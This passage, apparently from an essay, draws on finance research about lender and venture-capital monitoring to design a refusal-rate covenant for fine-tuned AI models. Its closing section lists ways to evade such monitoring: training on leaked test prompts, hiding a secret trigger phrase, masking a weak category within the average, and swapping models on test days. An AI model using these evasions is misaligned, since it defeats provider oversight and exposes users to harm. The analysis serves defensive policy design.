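One of their cases shows how a lender can tighten its control in steps. In 2005, Digital Generation Systems had more debt than its loan covenant allowed. Its lenders waived the breach, but cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point and halved the amount it could invest. They also began checking its investment every quarter instead of every year. The company had very strong cash flow the following year.

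However, more intervention is not always better. Colonnello's *Benign Neglect of Covenant Violations* found that banks with more capital intervened less after a breach, and that their borrowers performed better. This is only an association, but it is a reason to doubt that lenders always intervene for the borrower's good, since a bank short of capital may be protecting itself.

### How closely lenders look

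Covenants give a lender rights only after something has gone wrong, and someone has to notice the problem. *Bank monitoring* (Gustafson, Ivanov and Meisenzahl, 2021) measured how closely banks monitor loans they share with other lenders. Banks typically asked for information at least once a month, but only about 20% of the loans involved site visits or outside appraisals. Banks monitored more when the lead bank had stronger incentives and when the borrower's finances got worse. Loans that were monitored more closely had more covenant breaches later, which could mean that monitoring uncovers problems, that banks choose the right borrowers to watch, or both.

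*Bank Monitoring with On-Site Inspections* (Heitz, Martin and Ufier, 2022) came closer to measuring what a visit achieves. It studied nearly 30,000 construction loans from one bank, which paid out each loan in stages as the builder completed work such as the foundations. Before a payment, the bank could send an independent inspector at the borrower's expense. The bank refused more payments after reports with more negative words, so it was using what it learned. The 2026 version in the *Journal of Finance* also reports this result.

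Heitz and colleagues used the payment schedule, which the bank fixed at the start, to separate the effect of inspections from the bank's habit of inspecting risky projects. Loans with more frequent payment requests gave the bank more occasions to inspect. They estimated that one more inspection per 100 days lowered the chance of default by 3.64 percentage points, from an average of about 5%.

That is a very large effect, and it cannot hold for each further inspection, because two more would push the default rate below zero. The schedule also barely predicted inspections strongly enough to pass the usual statistical test. Smaller, more frequent payments might reduce defaults even if nobody inspected, because a dishonest builder can run off with less at a time. The combination of staged payments and inspections probably works, but it is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from the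 inspections alone. The bank later failed, despite inspecting more and refusing more payments as its troubles grew.

### What venture investors do with their rights

Venture capitalists buy part of a young company and often join its board. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) found that their contracts often make control depend on the company's results. If the company does badly, the investors can gain full control, and if it does well, they give most of their control back. *Venture Capitalists and the Oversight of Private Firms* (Lerner, 1995) found that venture capitalists were more likely to sit on the boards of nearby companies, which suggests that travel limits how much they monitor.

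*The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) uses new airline routes as a natural experiment to study the effect of monitoring. A new route between an investor's city and a company's city makes it easier for the investor to visit, but does not affect the investor's choice of that company years earlier. The sample covers almost 23,000 US companies and includes 1,131 pairs of investors and companies for which a new route shortened the round trip, by an average of 126 minutes.

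After the change, the companies produced 3.1% more patents, and each patent received 5.8% more citations. Their probability of going public rose by 1.0%, and their probability of either going public or being sold for a substantial sum rose by 1.4%. A booming city might attract both airlines and inventors, so Bernstein and colleagues compared companies with others in the same city and year, and did the same for investors. The effect came mainly from lead investors, who do most of the monitoring. In a separate survey of 306 venture investors, almost 90% said a direct flight would lead them to visit more often.

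These visits may have helped as much by providing advice and contacts as by preventing misconduct. The study measures both effects together, so it is clearer evidence for involvement by a knowledgeable investor than for policing.

### Loans with few covenants

Most bank loans require regular tests of the borrower's finances, usually every quarter. Bonds and "covenant-lite" loans usually require a test only when the borrower does something specific, such as taking on new debt. Covenant-lite loans are common among leveraged loans, which go to companies that already owe a lot, and the lead bank often sells most of such a loan to other investors. Borrowers often have a separate bank credit line that still requires regular tests, so a bank may be monitoring a borrower even if its loan has few covenants.

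Leveraged loans make up 43% of the market for loans shared among several lenders, according to the University of Florida (2024). Jiang, Kundu and Xu found that banks that had sold most of a loan often kept monitoring it, although one would expect them to stop. The UCLA Anderson Review, which summarises their study, attributes this to a tax change that made loans cheaper to renegotiate. After the change, lenders with smaller stakes asked for financial statements and inspections more often than a comparison group with larger stakes.

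The study qualifies the idea that a monitor needs a lot to lose, though it does not compare loans with and without covenants. It may be enough that the monitor can act on what it finds with little effort or loss. An AI provider that can easily add a filter or order a retest has a reason to look for problems even if its own losses are small, but one that can only respond by banning a paying customer may prefer not to know.

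### Gains for the firm and harm to outsiders

These studies measure investment, cash flow, share prices, defaults, patents and sales of companies. They show whether monitoring helped the firm or its funders, but rarely how it affected anyone else. Chava and Roberts warn against treating even the fall in investment as good or bad for the company, because a lender may stop a wasteful project or a valuable one.

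Research on how monitoring affects people other than lenders and shareholders has found mixed results. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* used US census data to follow individual workplaces after their owners breached a loan covenant. The companies cut many jobs and sold or closed more sites, mostly outside their main business or where performance was poor. These cuts help explain why lenders and shareholders were better off afterward, but part of that gain was a loss to the workers whose jobs were cut.

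A monitor that profits from a customer's success may encourage harm. Suppose a company fine-tunes a sales model that misleads buyers, who lose $200,000, while the provider earns an extra $20,000 in fees. A provider that monitored like a lender would see a growing customer that can easily pay its bills. Financial studies therefore give good evidence that monitors with real power can change a firm's conduct, but very little evidence that they would use that power to protect third parties.

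### Which conditions hold for fine-tuning

Monitoring in finance works under conditions that may not hold for AI models. The judgements in the table assume that contracts are roughly as they were in late 2026.

| Condition | Hosted by the provider | Hosted by a cloud company | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The monitor can see the relevant act** | Largely. It can read the training file, test the model and check any logs it keeps, but it rarely sees the victims | The host can. The provider often cannot, because the host keeps the logs | No. The provider sees only versions that people publish |
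| **It loses money when things go wrong** | Weakly. Fines, claims and scandals cost it something, but victims can seldom trace the model | Weakly. Two companies share the blame, and each can leave the work to the other | Very weakly. It may earn nothing from the fine-tuner and is hard to hold responsible |
| **It can intervene before the damage** | Yes for a model that fails a test before release; often too late for misuse that emerges in use | The host can. The provider has to persuade the host to act | Only before it releases the weights |
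| **The monitored party cannot easily leave** | Partly. An honest customer would lose its tuned model; a criminal can use an open one | Partly, for the same reasons | No. The fine-tuner already has the model |
| **There are few enough relationships for close attention** | Not for every customer, but yes for a small high-risk group | Not for every customer; the host may know its largest ones well | No. The provider does not know who they all are |
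| **The parties can define a breach in advance** | Yes for lost safeguards; hardly for fraud that consists of ordinary text | Yes, if provider and host agree on the test | Yes on paper, but nobody has to run the test |

A fine-tuner can leave a model provider more easily than a borrower can leave a bank. The borrower has to repay the loan, usually by finding another lender willing to take on a company in breach of its loan terms. The fine-tuner owes nothing when it leaves, and an open-weight model may be good enough for its purposes. Threatening to withdraw access therefore works on a company whose product depends on the model, but hardly at all on someone who needs a model for a week.

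Monitoring can be practical even with many customers. The bank in the construction study handled nearly 30,000 loans by hiring outside inspectors, and it inspected repeat borrowers less often. An AI provider can likewise use software for routine tests and have its reviewers focus on the riskiest cases.

Cloud hosting meets several of the conditions if the host is the monitor, but the developer may be better at judging the model's weaknesses. In shared loans, the lead bank does most of the monitoring on behalf of the others, who know that it is responsible. A developer and a host could copy this with a contract clause that says which of them tests tuned models and requires that company to send the other its results. Without such a clause, each may assume that the other is checking.

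Open weights meet almost none of the conditions after release. The comparison with lending still helps with the decision to release, because the developer has the most power before release, just as a construction bank has the most power before it pays out. A staged release lets the developer stop after a bad report, as the bank can.

### A covenant for a tuned model

A refusal test is one of the few things in fine-tuning that resembles a financial covenant, because the parties can agree on a minimum score and on what happens if the model falls below it. Suppose the developer of the school app tunes a hosted chat model that originally refuses 97% of unsafe requests. The agreement could require the tuned model to refuse at least 94%.

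Accountants call the distance between a borrower's figure and the threshold "covenant slack" (Ferracuti 2024). Here it would start at three percentage points. Banks tend to allow little slack. Among the companies that Chava and Roberts studied, 31% of those with a net worth covenant and 37% of those with a current-ratio covenant breached it at some point. Breaches this frequent are tolerable only because lenders usually respond mildly.

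The agreement also has to define what counts as a refusal. Chava and Roberts chose to study net worth and the current ratio partly because these measures have standard definitions, whereas "debt" can mean different things in different loans. A model that apologises and then gives the instructions anyway has not refused, so the rule should count a response as a refusal only if it withholds the harmful help.

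For each test, the provider would draw 1,000 unsafe requests at random from a much larger secret collection. Treating one failed test as a breach would raise too many false alarms. A model that still refuses 95% of such requests after ordinary tuning is within the rules, but it would fail about 7% of tests by chance, scoring below 940. Over twelve monthly tests, it would have a 57% chance of failing at least once. If a breach also requires failing a second test with new requests, the chance of a false breach falls to about 5% a year. A model that really refuses only 88% would fail both tests almost every time.

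The provider's rights would then grow with the seriousness of the problem:

| Stage | Trigger | What the fine-tuner must do | What the provider may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | One score below 94% | Nothing yet | Run a second test at once |
| **Breach** | Second score also below 94% | Restore the safeguards within 14 days | Filter the model's responses, test it weekly and pause further training except for repairs |
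| **Block** | No repair after 14 days, or both scores below 80% | Go back to a version that passed, or retrain | Take the tuned model out of service, but leave the account open |
| **Emergency** | Credible evidence of serious harm under way | Preserve records and cooperate | Suspend the account immediately, with reasons and an appeal afterwards |
| **Recovery** | Two scores of at least 94% in a row | Keep the repaired version in use | Must lift the restrictions |

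The last row follows the venture contracts, in which investors give control back when the company does well. Without a similar term, a provider could keep its emergency powers long after the problem had gone.

If the school app's model scores 880 and then 884, its developer gets 14 days to repair it. The provider tells the developer which kinds of request failed, and the developer adds some examples of good refusals and retrains the model. On day nine, the new version scores 955 and 951. The provider removes the filter and goes back to monthly tests. The developer has lost a few days and paid for another training job, but the app has stayed online.

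A cure period is risky without the filter. If the app receives ten unsafe requests a day, a model that refuses 88% of them will answer about 17 in 14 days, compared with four for the original model. A filter that stops 80% of those answers would cut that to about three. If the provider has no filter for the type of harm involved, it should shorten the cure period or block the model at once.

After a breach, lenders often relax a covenant's threshold to suit the borrower's weaker finances. This is reasonable because they bear most of the resulting risk themselves. If a provider lowered the refusal threshold for a struggling customer, it would be accepting risk on behalf of people who had no say, so the agreement should not allow this.

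A cloud host could enforce the same covenant if it had the developer's test and the right to block the model. If the fine-tuner downloads the weights, the provider can run the test only once, before the download. This is more like the occasional test in a bond than the regular test in a bank loan.

### How people could game it

If the 1,000 requests leaked, a fine-tuner could train the model to refuse exactly those and answer everything else. Drawing new requests from a large secret collection makes this harder, though a fine-tuner who tests often could still learn which subjects matter. The provider should therefore report results only by category, never by individual request, and reword some requests each time. A large gap between scores on the old and new wordings would suggest that someone had trained the model for the test.

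A cleverer fine-tuner could train the model to comply only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. A refusal test would probably miss this, so the provider still needs to check the training file and the traffic.

An average can also hide a dangerous gap. If requests for malicious code make up 2% of the test, a model could answer all of them, refuse 97% of the rest, and still have an overall refusal rate of about 95%. Setting a threshold for each category prevents this, but each category needs enough requests to measure the refusal rate reliably. With only 20 requests in a category, a model that refuses 95% of such requests will answer three or more about 8% of the time by chance.

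A fine-tuner might also get round the rule by using a safe version for the monthly test and switching to an unsafe one the next day. On its own servers, the provider can prevent this by testing the copy that is serving customers, on dates it does not announce. It also needs to link accounts held by the same fine-tuner, who could otherwise open a new one and start again with a clean record.

The provider also has reasons to cheat. It might choose an easy test so that it never has to act, or quietly waive breaches by its largest customers. It might also set a tight threshold and charge for every waiver, much as the lenders to Digital Generation Systems charged more interest. Banning waiver fees would remove that reason for setting a tight threshold, and an outside auditor could compare how the provider treated large and small customers with similar scores. Neither safeguard would catch the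 fraudster with the bank letters, who would pass the test without cheating.

No study seems to have tested a covenant of this kind, but a provider that adopted one could use Chava and Roberts's method. Tuned models that score 93.5% and 94.5% should be similar, so any later difference between them would probably come from the covenant. Serious incidents are too rare to use as the outcome. If they affected 2% of models without the covenant and 1% with it, a reliable comparison would need about 2,300 models on each side of the threshold. The provider could instead measure how many unsafe requests each model answered in the following three months. It would also have to count the customers who left after a breach, because otherwise a criminal's move to an open-weight model would be counted as a success.
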